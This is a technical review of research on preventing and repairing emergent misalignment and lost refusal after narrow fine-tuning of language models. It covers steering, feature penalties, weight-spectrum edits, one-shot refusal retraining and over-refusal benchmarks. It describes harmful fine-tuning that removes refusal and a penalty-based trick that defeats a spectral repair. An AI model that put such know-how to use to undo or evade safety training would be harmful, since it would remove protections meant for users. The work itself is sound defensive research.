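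The side effect was large by comparison. On requests such as writing villain dialogue or explaining malware, the model's preference for a capable answer over a refusal fell from 9.31 to 3.50 nats, but it was 9.56 when Nadaf blocked the random subspace instead. The choice of weight directions therefore matters, but this one gave little protection and made the model worse at portraying bad characters.

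### Adding the direction, and the danger of subtracting it

Preventative steering, from *Persona Vectors*, adds the vector for an unwanted trait, such as evil, during fine-tuning and removes it before deployment. Adding the vector temporarily strengthens the trait, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model then doesn't need to shift along that direction to fit the data. This is why w stays at 0 in the example when the researcher adds 3.

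The method doesn't need a misaligned model, but someone has to guess which trait the data might teach. The steering strength also matters. In the example, adding 1 instead of 3 would leave w at 2, and adding 5 would push it to −2. Nadaf reports that Chen and colleagues found that steering at a single layer didn't always stop the model from acquiring the trait.

Preventative steering could also weaken the model's performance on the intended task. If the task relies on the added direction, the weights never learn that part, and the model loses it when the vector is removed.

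Subtracting the persona direction during training can make the model worse, even though it seems the more natural approach. When Drake and Eberstadt subtracted it while fully fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. Random vectors of the same length left the rate at or below its original level. Nadaf describes an earlier version of this result, in which the rate rose to 51% in a 7B model with one training run per condition. Drake and Eberstadt have since repeated it with three random seeds, so an unlucky run is no longer a likely explanation.

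They attribute the reversal to training overcompensating for the subtraction, as in the example where w reaches 6. They also found that steering towards the persona during training did not make the model broadly misaligned, which also fits the example. Projection, which sets the component to zero, lowered misalignment with the same kind of data and full fine-tuning, so it should not be confused with subtraction, which pushes the component below zero. They observed the reversal in one model family trained on openly harmful data, and it may not occur with LoRA.

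Inoculation prompting applies a similar idea through text. The trainer adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, so the model can fit the examples without behaving worse when the instruction is absent. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment on insecure code, this cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to 0.0%, and the share of coherent code rose from 65% to 87%.

Nadaf tested inoculation only at the first training step. The added instruction made that step push the model less towards misaligned answers, and scrambled text of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. He did not train the model to the end, so this result alone doesn't show that inoculation prevents misalignment.

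The fine-tuning method also affects how misaligned a model becomes. A 32B Qwen2.5 model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after low-rank LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. But training on openly harmful advice led to a rate of about 22% even with full fine-tuning, so full fine-tuning isn't a general defence.

### Penalising twenty features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise selected sparse-autoencoder features during training. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an autoencoder for the output of layer 20 of 32. Even the smallest autoencoder they used has more than 60,000 features, so they narrowed the choice in three stages:

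1. They compared the original model with a misaligned fine-tune on 44 prompts, and kept the features whose average strength had risen or fallen most.
2. They steered with each candidate, to check that it could both make the original model misaligned and make the misaligned model better.
3. They varied the steering strength and ranked the candidates by their largest effect within a limit on incoherent answers, such as 10%.

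This left 20 features. If zₖ is a feature's strength in the model during training and zₖ⁰ is its strength in the original model on the same token, the penalty is

Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)² + Σ max(0, zₖ⁰ − zₖ)²

The first sum covers features that rose in the misaligned model, and the second covers features that fell. The total loss is the ordinary loss plus λ times the average penalty. If a feature in the first group originally had a strength of 2, raising it to 3.5 adds 2.25 to the penalty, while lowering it to 1 adds nothing. Unlike projection, the penalty lets the model keep using the features as before.

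After ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice, 40% of the model's answers were misaligned on prompts not used to choose the features. With λ = 1,000, the rate fell to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. With λ = 100,000, it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Much of this incoherence came from the later layers, which could still adapt to the blocked features. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all layers after layer 20, the penalty cut misalignment from 38% to 3% and coherence stayed near normal.

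The features found with financial data also worked in other domains. Across six domains, a penalty with λ = 13,000 reduced misalignment by 93% on average. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.14% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. The narrow task was to give bad advice or write vulnerable code, so the models lost most of their broad misalignment but largely kept the narrow bad behaviour. This makes it less likely that narrow bad behaviour and broad misalignment are inseparable in general, although each domain had only 30 to 100 test prompts for the narrow task.

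The selection stages mattered, since penalising random features, or those that had changed most, reduced misalignment less or not at all. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also report that their method balanced safety and task performance better than preventative steering, inoculation prompting, steering after training, or penalising departures from the original model's token probabilities. They ran these comparisons themselves, and other researchers might tune the competing methods differently.

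### Why misalignment returns

All those results come from one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. They considered three explanations.

It seems less likely that the features changed meaning as the model changed, because the autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, although good reconstruction doesn't prove that each feature kept its meaning. The layers after layer 20 might have contributed by learning to bypass the penalty, but they can't be the only cause, because misalignment also returned when they were frozen.

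The evidence best supports the remaining explanation, that fine-tuning produced misalignment through other directions at or before layer 20. Replacing the misaligned model's layer 20 activation with the original model's at each generated token eliminated misalignment. A new search at that layer also found more features that could control misalignment. Penalising these along with the original 20 features kept misalignment lower during long training.

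When a penalty covers only a small set of features, training still favours using others. In the one-coordinate example, the penalty leaves w at 1, and training could make up the missing 2 through another coordinate with the same effect. Chen and colleagues had a similar failure when they penalised growth along a persona vector. According to Nadaf, the model learned to represent the trait along different directions.

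The directions that can produce misalignment therefore outnumber the twenty features that Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose to block. Nadaf's projection still worked after a second pass through the data, but it hasn't been tested for a similarly long time. It also acted at three layers of a different model, so the two experiments don't show that projection is more durable than a penalty.

### Strengthening alignment before anyone fine-tunes

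The methods above require control over fine-tuning. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, propose a defence that a developer can apply before releasing a model. They take the alignment update ΔW (aligned weights minus base weights) and amplify its leading directions:

W_new = W_base + ΔW + αUₖUₖᵀΔW

The columns of Uₖ are the first k left singular vectors of ΔW. With α = 1.25, the update becomes 2.25 times as strong along these directions. If fine-tuning then reduces the update along one of them by 0.9 times its original strength, 1.35 times the original strength remains, instead of 0.1.

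To choose k, Perin and colleagues kept only the first k components of the alignment update in each weight matrix. They looked for the smallest k at which harmful requests succeeded at a rate within one percentage point of the fully aligned model's. For Llama-2-7B, aligned with DPO on 65,600 examples, k was 6. The model has seven large matrices in each of its 32 layers, so LoX acts on more than a thousand weight directions.

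They then fine-tuned the model with and without LoX. The percentages of harmful requests that succeeded afterwards were:

| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11 | 0 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 52 | 7 |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 32 | 9 |
| Identity Shifting (an attack on the model's identity) | 84.3 | 42.3 |
| Pure Bad (harmful examples) | 63 | 9 |

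Performance on the trained tasks changed little. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 37.1% to 36.5%, and helpfulness after training on Dolly rose slightly. Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data gave better protection on Dolly, Alpaca and Identity Shifting, but 57% of harmful requests still succeeded after training on Pure Bad. Mixing in safety examples also requires cooperation from whoever does the fine-tuning.

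LoX was less reliable in other models. In a Llama-2-7B model aligned with only 22,500 examples, it raised the Identity Shifting attack's success rate from 69.3% to 81.3%. In two versions of Mistral-7B, it barely helped against fine-tuning on Alpaca. One version produced nonsense at the usual strength, so Perin and colleagues reduced α to 0.5. LoX also gave no protection against fine-tuning on GSM8K at the highest learning rate they tried.

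These results are consistent with Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that the leading alignment directions aren't specific to safety. LoX works only if those directions support safety, but they can support other abilities too. This overlap may be one reason too much amplification breaks the model. Perin and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests, so their results don't show whether LoX prevents emergent misalignment.

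### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in what someone must have before training begins.

| Method | Needed in advance | Directions used | Cost to the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAFT | A misaligned fine-tune and a person to interpret directions | Selected components or features | Severe without careful selection |
| Drake and Eberstadt's projection | Misaligned and aligned answers | 1 | Coding skill kept |
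| Nadaf's projection | Descriptions of reckless and cautious speakers | Up to 4 at each of 3 layers | Narrow behaviour lost |
| Preventative steering | A description of the trait | 1 per trait | Higher than BLOCK-EM's for similar protection |
| BLOCK-EM | A misaligned fine-tune and a sparse autoencoder | 20 features at one layer | About 4% |
| LoX | Base and aligned weights | 6 per matrix in the main model | 0.6 points on GSM8K |

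For a company that runs a fine-tuning service, BLOCK-EM has the best evidence that it prevents broad misalignment while preserving the narrow task, provided that training is short. Ustaomeroglu and Qu have published their feature sets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so users of that model can skip the search for features. A company with a different model would have to make a misaligned version of it to find the features, or use a method that starts from a description of the trait.

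The downside for ordinary customers is harder to predict because most of these experiments used deliberately harmful training data. A customer who wants a better mathematics tutor has no use for a method that preserves bad advice. Of these methods, only LoX has results here for useful tasks such as mathematics and following general instructions. It is also the only one suited to a developer who won't control later training, for example because the weights will be published. The developer must apply it before release.

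## Repairing a model after narrow fine-tuning

Developers often discover the damage only after fine-tuning. They usually have the original and fine-tuned weights, but may not have the training data if a customer supplied it. A good repair restores the lost safety and keeps what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Several methods restore lost refusal quickly and with little compute, at least for the kinds of damage their inventors tested. There is much less evidence on repairing emergent misalignment, and most attempts to do it by editing the weights have failed.

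### Baselines

Going back to the original weights undoes all the damage, but also all the intended training. A compromise is to go part of the way:

W = W_before + a(W_after − W_before)

Setting a = 1 leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged, and a = 0 restores the original. Values in between shrink every part of the update equally, so interpolation helps only if the damage fades faster than the new skill as a decreases.

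In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fully fine-tuned two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on seven tasks and tested each on nine unrelated benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points and 55 rose by at least three. Interpolation recovered 76% of the losses on average. It kept 97.5% of the accuracy on the trained task, but only 56% of the gains on the unrelated benchmarks.

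Another baseline is to put a few worked examples in the original model's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. The model's weights don't change, so there is no damage to repair, but accuracy is usually lower than with fine-tuning, as in Janapati and Ji's comparison.

The developer can also fine-tune the damaged model again on harmless data or on examples of refusal. One of the methods below uses a single example.

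### Removing the largest directions of the weight update

A more selective repair splits each matrix's update into parts and removes only some of them. The singular value decomposition writes the update as a sum:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

For an input x, each term multiplies the component of x along vᵢ by σᵢ and adds that much of uᵢ to the matrix's output. To repair the model, one subtracts the first k terms from the fine-tuned weights. If the singular values are 5, 3, 1 and 1, the squared length of the update is 36, and subtracting the first two terms removes 34 of that. The method requires both sets of weights but no training data.

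*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tests this on four models, each fine-tuned on 5 to 100 harmful examples. The researchers used LoRA of rank 16 on only the four attention matrices in each layer and made three passes through the data. After this training, the models refused almost no harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused after repair, as a range over runs:

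| Model | Top 1 removed | Top 2 removed | Top 4 removed | 2 random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4–98 | 76–100 | 94–98 | 0–14 |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 94–100 | 100 | 100 | 0–6 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 98–100 | 100 | 100 | 0–26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 88–100 | 100 | 100 | 0–26 |

The repaired models didn't become overcautious. In a subset of these runs, they refused 0.8% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 3.5% for the original models. Refusal recovered slightly less on two other sets of harmful requests, where the repaired models refused 81% and 82%, compared with 88% and 94% for the original models.

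"Two directions" means two in each adapted matrix. The repair removes 256 weight directions in total across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. This count can't be compared with the single refusal direction in the activations.

Two random directions hold much less of the update than the top two, so the random control doesn't show that the choice of directions matters. In another experiment from the same work, the researchers shrank the whole update in Llama-3.1-8B to less than a fifth of its length, and the model refused only 28 to 70% of harmful requests. In runs of the same kind, removing the top two directions leaves more than half of the update's length but restores refusal more fully. The damage in these runs therefore seems concentrated in the top directions.

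### When two directions are too few

The repair becomes much less reliable after ordinary changes to the training. After attention-only training, removing the top two directions restored refusal in Llama-3.1-8B to 99% of its original level. When the researchers adapted all seven large matrices in each layer, the same removal restored refusal to 74%. When they trained these matrices for eight passes instead of three, it restored refusal to 35%.

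The repair worked less well after eight passes of training than after one, possibly because the directions it left in place had grown large enough to suppress refusal without the top two. The update was more than three times as long after eight passes. From the average figures, the part left after removing the top two directions was about 0.14 in length after one pass and 0.44 after eight. The top two held 50% of the squared length after one pass and 61% after eight, so the longer training had not spread the update over more directions, and the repair removed a larger share of it.

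Someone who knows about the repair can defeat it. The researchers added a penalty on large leading directions during harmful training. This spread the update almost evenly over all 16 available directions, so the top two held only 15% of its squared length. Removing those two left refusal at zero.

Fine-tuning data can also mix harmful examples with useful ones. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples, of which 5, 15 or 35% were harmful, with three runs for each mixture. Removing the top four directions restored refusal to 98–100% in all nine runs. It also restored refusal to 91–99% when they combined 100 harmful examples with up to 800 harmless ones.

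Removing four directions every time would sometimes remove more of the useful training than necessary. Two of the nine runs needed only one direction removed to restore refusal, six needed two, and one needed four. But the share held by the top two directions (65 to 67%) and the participation ratio (3.5 to 3.9) were nearly the same in all nine, so neither statistic could be used to choose how many directions to remove.

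The spectrum was also a poor predictor of failed repairs. Using 75 harmless fine-tunes as a baseline, the researchers flagged updates that were unusually evenly spread. This identified only 3 of 14 failed repairs. Ten of the eleven missed were ordinary fine-tunes whose spectra looked normal. The only reliable way to choose k is to try several values and test the model each time.

How much the repair reduces performance on the intended task depends heavily on the metric. At the smallest k that restored refusal, the repaired models kept 98% of the improvement in the probability they assigned to reference answers, but only 28% of the improvement in ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a model's output matches a reference answer. A developer who checked only the probabilities would conclude that the repair had almost no effect on task performance.

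### Putting the refusal direction back

If refusal depends on one direction in the activations, adding that direction back while the model runs should be an even simpler repair. The same researchers tried this at several strengths and in several groups of layers. The best setting in Llama-3.1-8B restored refusal to only 37%, compared with 92% in the original model. One setting in Qwen raised refusal to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests.

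Copying the original model's entire activation at one layer into the damaged model, for every token, restored refusal to between 85 and 100% at the layers reported. The next test added back only the part of the difference between the original and damaged activations that lay along one direction, the leading singular direction of those differences across the test prompts. In Llama, this recovered at most 39% of the full copy's effect, and nothing at some layers. In OLMo-2-13B, it recovered 89% of the effect at one layer and all of it at another.

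The number of directions needed to repair a model therefore differs between models, as does the number needed to remove refusal. The two numbers can also differ within one model. In Llama, ablating one direction is enough to stop refusal, but restoring the leading direction of the damage doesn't bring refusal back. Fine-tuning may also have damaged the smaller components that feed into the main direction in Pan and colleagues' results.

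### Retraining on a single refusal

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repair the damaged model by fine-tuning it on one more example. The example pairs a question about how to bypass system security checks with a short refusal. Training on it ten times takes one or two minutes of GPU time.

They chose this example from 256 candidates. The selection method looks for an example that, after training, keeps the model's token probabilities close to the original model's on harmful requests and close to the fine-tuned model's on the intended task. The table shows the results for models fine-tuned on school mathematics (GSM8K) mixed with 100 harmful examples:

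| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, original (%) | After fine-tuning | After repair | Mathematics accuracy before repair (%) | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5 | 93.6 | 0.0 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 23.6 | 97.0 | 17.3 | 51.2 | 51.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1 | 96.4 | 10.0 | 80.3 | 80.2 |

The repair also worked on models trained on 1,000 harmful examples, and on models whose training data included a harmful answer to the same question used in the repair. Ten examples were enough to repair GPT-4.1, whose fine-tuning service requires at least ten.

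How well a repair works depends on which refusal example it uses. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 95% of harmful requests. Repairing the model with one general refusal example lowered this rate to between 0 and 0.3%, but a refusal about malware lowered it only to 16.4%. Using more examples improved safety only slightly and reduced performance on the task.

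Performance on the intended task and general benchmarks barely changed, but those tests wouldn't show whether the model had started refusing harmless questions about security. Anyone who repairs a model this way should test it separately on such questions.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the method's success to low rank. They computed the gradient of the loss on the safe example, which is the direction in which training first moves each weight matrix, and decomposed it in the same way as a weight update. The top 20 terms held 86 to 95% of the squared length, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues then edited the weights directly, without retraining:

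W ← W − c(σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ₂₀u₂₀v₂₀ᵀ)

where the terms come from the gradient and c sets the size of the step. They report that 20 directions were enough to return safety to its earlier level, and conclude that the intrinsic dimension of safety is below 20.

That conclusion is too strong, because the 20 directions are again per matrix. Llama-2-7B has 224 large matrices, so editing all of them would involve 4,480 weight directions. The gradient on a short conversation also has few directions, whatever the conversation is about. Each token adds one term of the form uvᵀ to a matrix's gradient, so the gradient's rank can't exceed the number of tokens.

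The overlap between different refusals is more informative. The gradient on one general refusal overlapped the average gradient on all the candidates by 0.75 to 0.94, on the same 0-to-1 scale used earlier for subspaces. This explains why one example can replace many. However, refusals tend to use similar words, so part of the overlap could come from learning to begin an answer with "Sorry". Comparing the gradients on harmless answers that are as similar in wording as the refusals would show how much.

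### Adding back part of a safety vector

Low-rank safety subspace fusion, or LSSF, obtains the correction from a model that someone has damaged on purpose. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, proceed in four steps:

1. Fine-tune the original model on 500 harmful examples to make an unsafe version.
2. Subtract the unsafe weights from the original weights. The difference is the safety vector, δ.
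3. Run the original model on 128 harmful requests with safe refusals, and find the leading directions in each matrix's outputs.
4. Project the safety vector onto those directions and add the result to the damaged model.

For each matrix, the last step is

W_repaired = W_after + αUUᵀδ

where the columns of U are the directions from step 3 and α sets the strength. The full method also gives more weight to the leading directions. The number of directions varies by matrix, because the method keeps adding them until they hold a chosen share of the spectrum's entropy. LSSF therefore doesn't provide a single count for safety.

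An earlier method, RESTA, adds the whole safety vector without projecting it. Zhou and colleagues compared the two on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on three tasks. The first two tasks are classification, scored by accuracy. The third is answering medical questions, scored by BLEU, another measure of similarity to reference answers. Refusal is on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. All figures are percentages:

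| Fine-tuning task | Task score, no repair | RESTA | LSSF | Refusal, no repair | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 86 | 69 | 85 | 4 | 51 | 100 |
| Yahoo questions | 63 | 25 | 64 | 4 | 33 | 100 |
| Medical answers | 44 | 18 | 42 | 11 | 91 | 99 |

Zhou and colleagues counted refusals with Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, but a safe answer isn't always a refusal. Of more than 91,000 answers from the layer-by-layer refusal experiments, Llama Guard rated nearly 9,000 as safe even though they contained no refusal phrase. The figures for LSSF therefore show that the repaired models gave safe answers, some of which may not have been refusals.

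The small loss in task performance appears to contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, who found no subspace that affected safety without affecting other abilities. Zhou and colleagues claim that their safety directions are separate from general ability. Their evidence comes from training Llama-3.1-8B to resist jailbreaks, which reduced its score on an instruction-following test from 82 to 35. When they added only the projected part of that change to the original model, the score stayed at 82 and AdvBench refusal rose from 87% to 98%.

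Both results could be right, because LSSF chooses directions based on the model's outputs on harmful requests, not on the size of the change in training. But projection also makes the added vector smaller, which could reduce the side effects regardless of which directions it keeps. Projecting onto a random subspace and scaling the result to the same length would test whether the choice of directions matters.

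### Keeping the large directions instead

Abro and Tahir repair models by keeping the large terms of the update and discarding the small ones, which is nearly the opposite of removing the top directions. They reason that training pushes the weights consistently towards solving the task, which produces a few large terms, while random variation between batches of training examples adds many small changes that don't help the task and may damage other abilities.

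Random-matrix theory gives a way to separate signal from noise. If the entries of a large n × n matrix are independent noise with standard deviation s, almost all its singular values lie below 2s√n. The best cut-off for recovering a few large terms from such noise is slightly higher, at about 2.31s√n. Since most of the terms are presumably noise, one can estimate s from the median singular value, which puts the cut-off at about 2.86 times the median. Terms with smaller singular values are discarded.

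In the 126 comparisons described above, this method recovered 81% of the losses, slightly more than interpolation. It kept 73% of the incidental gains, while interpolation kept 56%. It also kept 97.3% of the accuracy on the trained task, about the same as interpolation. In the most extreme case, fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on medical questions reduced its score on school mathematics from 93% to 1.1%. The method recovered 88% of that loss, though interpolation recovered 92%.

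The safety tests involved much milder damage. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on Winogrande, a set of puzzles about pronouns, lowered its refusal of harmful requests from 96% to 81%, and the repair raised it to 94.5%. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were 88%, 75.5% and 84%. The repair undid only about half of the damage to the Llama model on a separate scale of how harmful the answers are. Abro and Tahir used no harmful training data in these experiments, so the results don't show whether the method can repair a model that has almost entirely stopped refusing harmful requests.

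The rule also fails for LoRA, so the method is only suitable for full fine-tuning. If a rank-16 LoRA update has 4,096 singular values, at least 4,080 of them are zero. The median is therefore zero, so the cut-off is also zero and the method removes nothing.

Removing either the large directions or the small ones can restore refusal. One explanation is that the large directions follow whatever the training data mostly taught, so they would carry the harm after harmful training and the task after useful training. But removing one or two leading directions also worked when only 5% of the examples were harmful, so the proportion of harmful data can't be the whole explanation. The two sets of experiments also used different models and kinds of fine-tuning. Until someone tries both edits on the same damaged models, a developer can't tell from the training method or the spectrum alone which edit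 will help.

### Correcting emergent misalignment while the model runs

These methods were not designed for emergent misalignment, which shows up in answers to ordinary questions, where refusing would be the wrong response. A repair that teaches refusal could therefore leave the misalignment in place.

Projecting Nadaf's persona subspace out of an already misaligned model is much less effective than projecting it out during training. Doing so after training removed 36% of the misalignment (95% interval 17 to 52%), reducing the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to about 18%. Projecting out a random subspace had no effect. Nadaf concludes that the subspace is necessary for the misalignment to develop but carries only about a third of its expression afterwards. He can't tell whether the rest comes from other directions or from a weakness in the intervention.

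Soligo and colleagues' more effective direction is the better choice for repair. Computing it requires a misaligned model's own answers, but someone repairing a damaged model already has those.

Instead of ablating a harmful direction, one can push activations towards good behaviour. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compare three ways to do this. They had an aligned model answer 50 questions about its own mistakes, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to deflect. A classifier trained on the two sets of activations gave an honesty direction v and a boundary m between honest and dishonest activations. If p is an activation's component along v, the methods are:

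- fixed steering, which adds the same multiple of v to every activation;
- target steering, which moves p to a chosen value s, but only if p is below m;
- mirror steering, which reflects p to the other side of the boundary, at 2m − p, but only if p is below m.

Suppose the boundary is 0, the target is 3 and fixed steering adds 4. Three activations would change as follows:

| Method | p = −4 | p = −0.5 | p = 3 |
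|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Target | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mirror | 4 | 0.5 | 3 |

Fixed steering moves the third activation far beyond the usual range, although nothing was wrong with it. The other two methods leave it unchanged. This matches the results in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B, where fixed steering did the most damage to general ability and made the models repeat themselves in long conversations.

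In most of these experiments, a malicious system prompt caused the dishonesty. All three methods raised Llama's honesty score to roughly 62–77 out of 100, and the text stayed coherent. Herbster and colleagues report that the same direction also restored honesty in an emergently misaligned model, which is encouraging because they found the direction without using a misaligned fine-tune. But deception fits the common pattern of misaligned behaviours least well, so a gain in honesty is weak evidence that the model has stopped giving dangerous advice.

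Further training on harmless data may be a better repair than steering. In Gulati and Raval's vision-language model, it reduced misalignment more than steering did. Run-time methods such as steering also protect only the people who use the model through a service that applies them. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the correction.

### Editing the weights of a misaligned model

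A permanent edit to the weights would avoid that problem. Nadaf tried three, and none removed the misalignment.

To test whether the tendency to misbehave is separate from the ability to portray a bad character when asked, Nadaf extracted a direction for each, removed the portrayal component from the misalignment direction, and ablated what was left. If the two were separate, misalignment should have fallen much more than the ability to portray bad characters. Instead, that ability fell slightly more, though the difference was within the margin of error. This was the least sensitive of the three tests, so it doesn't rule out slight separation.

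Another edit subtracted the persona component from the weight updates of the medical, financial and sports models. Because that component is only 0.3% of the update, removing it had no more effect than removing a random part of the same size. Where Nadaf could detect an effect, the narrow behaviour fell more than the broad misalignment.

The third edit removed the persona directions from the outputs of the matrices that write to the residual stream. Steering the edited model still produced misalignment at the same strength, so the edit had not removed the underlying mechanism.

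All three edits assume that the matrices write directly along the persona directions, which they mostly don't, as the failure of the weight-gradient filter suggested. These results are therefore strong evidence against one way of translating activation directions into weight edits, though other weight edits might still work. The fine-tuning updates are about a hundred times more concentrated in the shared rank-8 weight subspace that Nadaf built from the three models, but he has not tried removing that subspace after training. Soligo and colleagues had some success with a related edit to a single adapter's output vector.

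### Choosing a repair for a given case

Suppose a company has fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 customer-support conversations, using LoRA of rank 16 on all seven large matrices in each layer. It still has the original weights. The fine-tuned model is much better at support but has lost more than half of its refusals. The company tries the cheap repairs and gets these invented results, where "alarming" requests are harmless ones that sound dangerous:

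| Version | Harmful requests refused (%) | Alarming requests refused (%) | Support score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95 | 4 | 60 |
| Original model with examples in the prompt | 95 | 4 | 68 |
| Fine-tuned model | 40 | 2 | 82 |
| Halfway between the two sets of weights | 71 | 3 | 75 |
| Top 2 directions removed | 78 | 3 | 73 |
| Top 4 directions removed | 93 | 4 | 66 |
| Retrained on one refusal | 94 | 5 | 81 |

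Removing four directions restores refusal but leaves the support score below that of the original model with examples in its prompt, so there would be no reason to use that version. Retraining on one refusal is the best choice because it restores refusal and lowers the support score by one point. If it had made the model refuse 30% of alarming requests, the company should have rejected it and tried LSSF, which requires making an unsafe version of the model first. Abro and Tahir's method is not an option because the company used LoRA.

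Suppose the company also asks the fine-tuned model ordinary questions unrelated to support, and 12% of the answers are misaligned. Retraining on one refusal lowers this only to 11%. The company should look for the cause in its data. If it finds a batch of conversations in which agents gave customers reckless advice, it can remove the batch and fine-tune the original model again. This requires another training run but doesn't depend on finding the right directions.

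If the company can't identify the bad examples, it can fine-tune the damaged model on good advice and retest it on the same questions. If misalignment persists, the company can compute a direction from the model's own misaligned and aligned answers and ablate it while the model runs. Ablating the direction this way only makes sense if the company serves the model itself. If the company plans to give customers the weights, going back to the original model and putting examples in the prompt would be safer, even though the support score falls from 82 to 68.

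## Judging whether a repair has worked

In the invented example, retraining on one refusal seemed to repair the support model, but those figures don't yet justify releasing it. The model may now refuse many harmless requests that the company never tested, or it may still misbehave on prompts that resemble its training data. A reviewer can run the checks that need only existing models before those that require new training runs.

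### Compare with a matched control

Any intervention changes a model somehow, so a reviewer first has to establish that the choice of directions mattered. The usual control removes the same number of random directions, but it doesn't match how much of the activation the intervention removes.

If four persona directions hold 3% of an activation's squared length in a model of width 5,120, it would take about 154 random directions to remove as much. Random directions can therefore match either the number of directions removed or the amount of squared length removed, but not both. One way to match both is to draw the four control directions from those along which the activations vary most.

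When a repair changes a weight update, the simplest control is to shrink the whole original update to the same length as the repaired one. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* uses this control to test a repair that projects the update onto directions computed from aligned and unaligned versions of the model. The projection worked better than shrinking after ordinary harmful fine-tuning, but no better against attackers who had prepared for a repair, so the choice of directions made no difference against those attackers.

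The control can also have its own effect. When Nadaf subtracted a random part of the weight update, the same size as the persona component, the preference for misaligned answers changed in two of the three models. It makes sense to run several random draws and report how much larger the repair's effect is than theirs.

### Ask nearby harmless questions

A repair that restores refusal can easily make the model refuse harmless requests too. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measures this by testing the model on harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones it answered before the repair.

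The researchers began with 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections, removed unsuitable ones, and gave the remaining 15,314 to eight open chat models. The WildGuard classifier identified 6,380 answers that gave harmful help. A judge model ranked these by how harmful they were, and the researchers reviewed the top 200 for each model by hand and kept 50 per model. This produced 400 confirmed failures, each matched to the model that gave the answer, which matters because there is nothing to repair when a model already refuses a prompt.

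For each failure, another language model writes 29 similar prompts. Nineteen are still harmful: ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling. The other ten are harmless. Five of these keep the structure of the original request, and five reuse its alarming words. If the original asked how to pick a neighbour's lock without leaving marks, a prompt with the same structure might ask how to clean a neighbour's window without leaving marks, and one with the same words might ask why some locks are harder to pick than others.

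There are two scores. One is the share of harmful prompts refused, out of the original and its 19 variants. The other is the share of the ten harmless prompts that the model doesn't refuse. Canesse and colleagues tested four steering methods that push activations towards refusal. AST does so on every prompt, CAST only when the activations match a chosen pattern, and AdaSteer with a strength that depends on how harmful the prompt seems. AlphaSteer learns a correction designed to leave harmless prompts alone. The table gives percentages for two of the models, with the change in MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, in points:

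| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful refused | Harmless answered | MMLU change | Gemma-3-4B: harmful refused | Harmless answered | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 97.1 | – | 18.2 | 98.8 | – |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | −2.5 | 65.8 | 94.8 | −10.2 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5 | 65.3 | −5.8 | 87.6 | 86.7 | −4.0 |
| AST | 88.4 | 47.8 | −6.2 | 87.1 | 28.4 | −17.2 |
| CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | −0.1 | 58.5 | 76.8 | −0.5 |

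Gemma refused 72% of the harmless neighbours with AST but 13% with AdaSteer, although the two methods worked equally well on harmful requests. A general exam can miss this damage. CAST barely changed either model's MMLU score, yet the share of harmless neighbours answered fell by 26 percentage points in Llama and 22 in Gemma.

The two kinds of harmless neighbour also reveal different faults. AlphaSteer's losses in Llama came mostly from harmless prompts that shared a harmful request's structure, and few came from those that shared its wording. A test set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, like the one in the company example, would have missed most of these losses.

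The scoring seems reliable enough for these comparisons. Three people labelled 202 responses, and WildGuard matched the majority label on 92.6% of them. Its errors were somewhat more often missed refusals than responses wrongly marked as refusals. The results were also stable when Canesse and colleagues had a different model write the neighbours.

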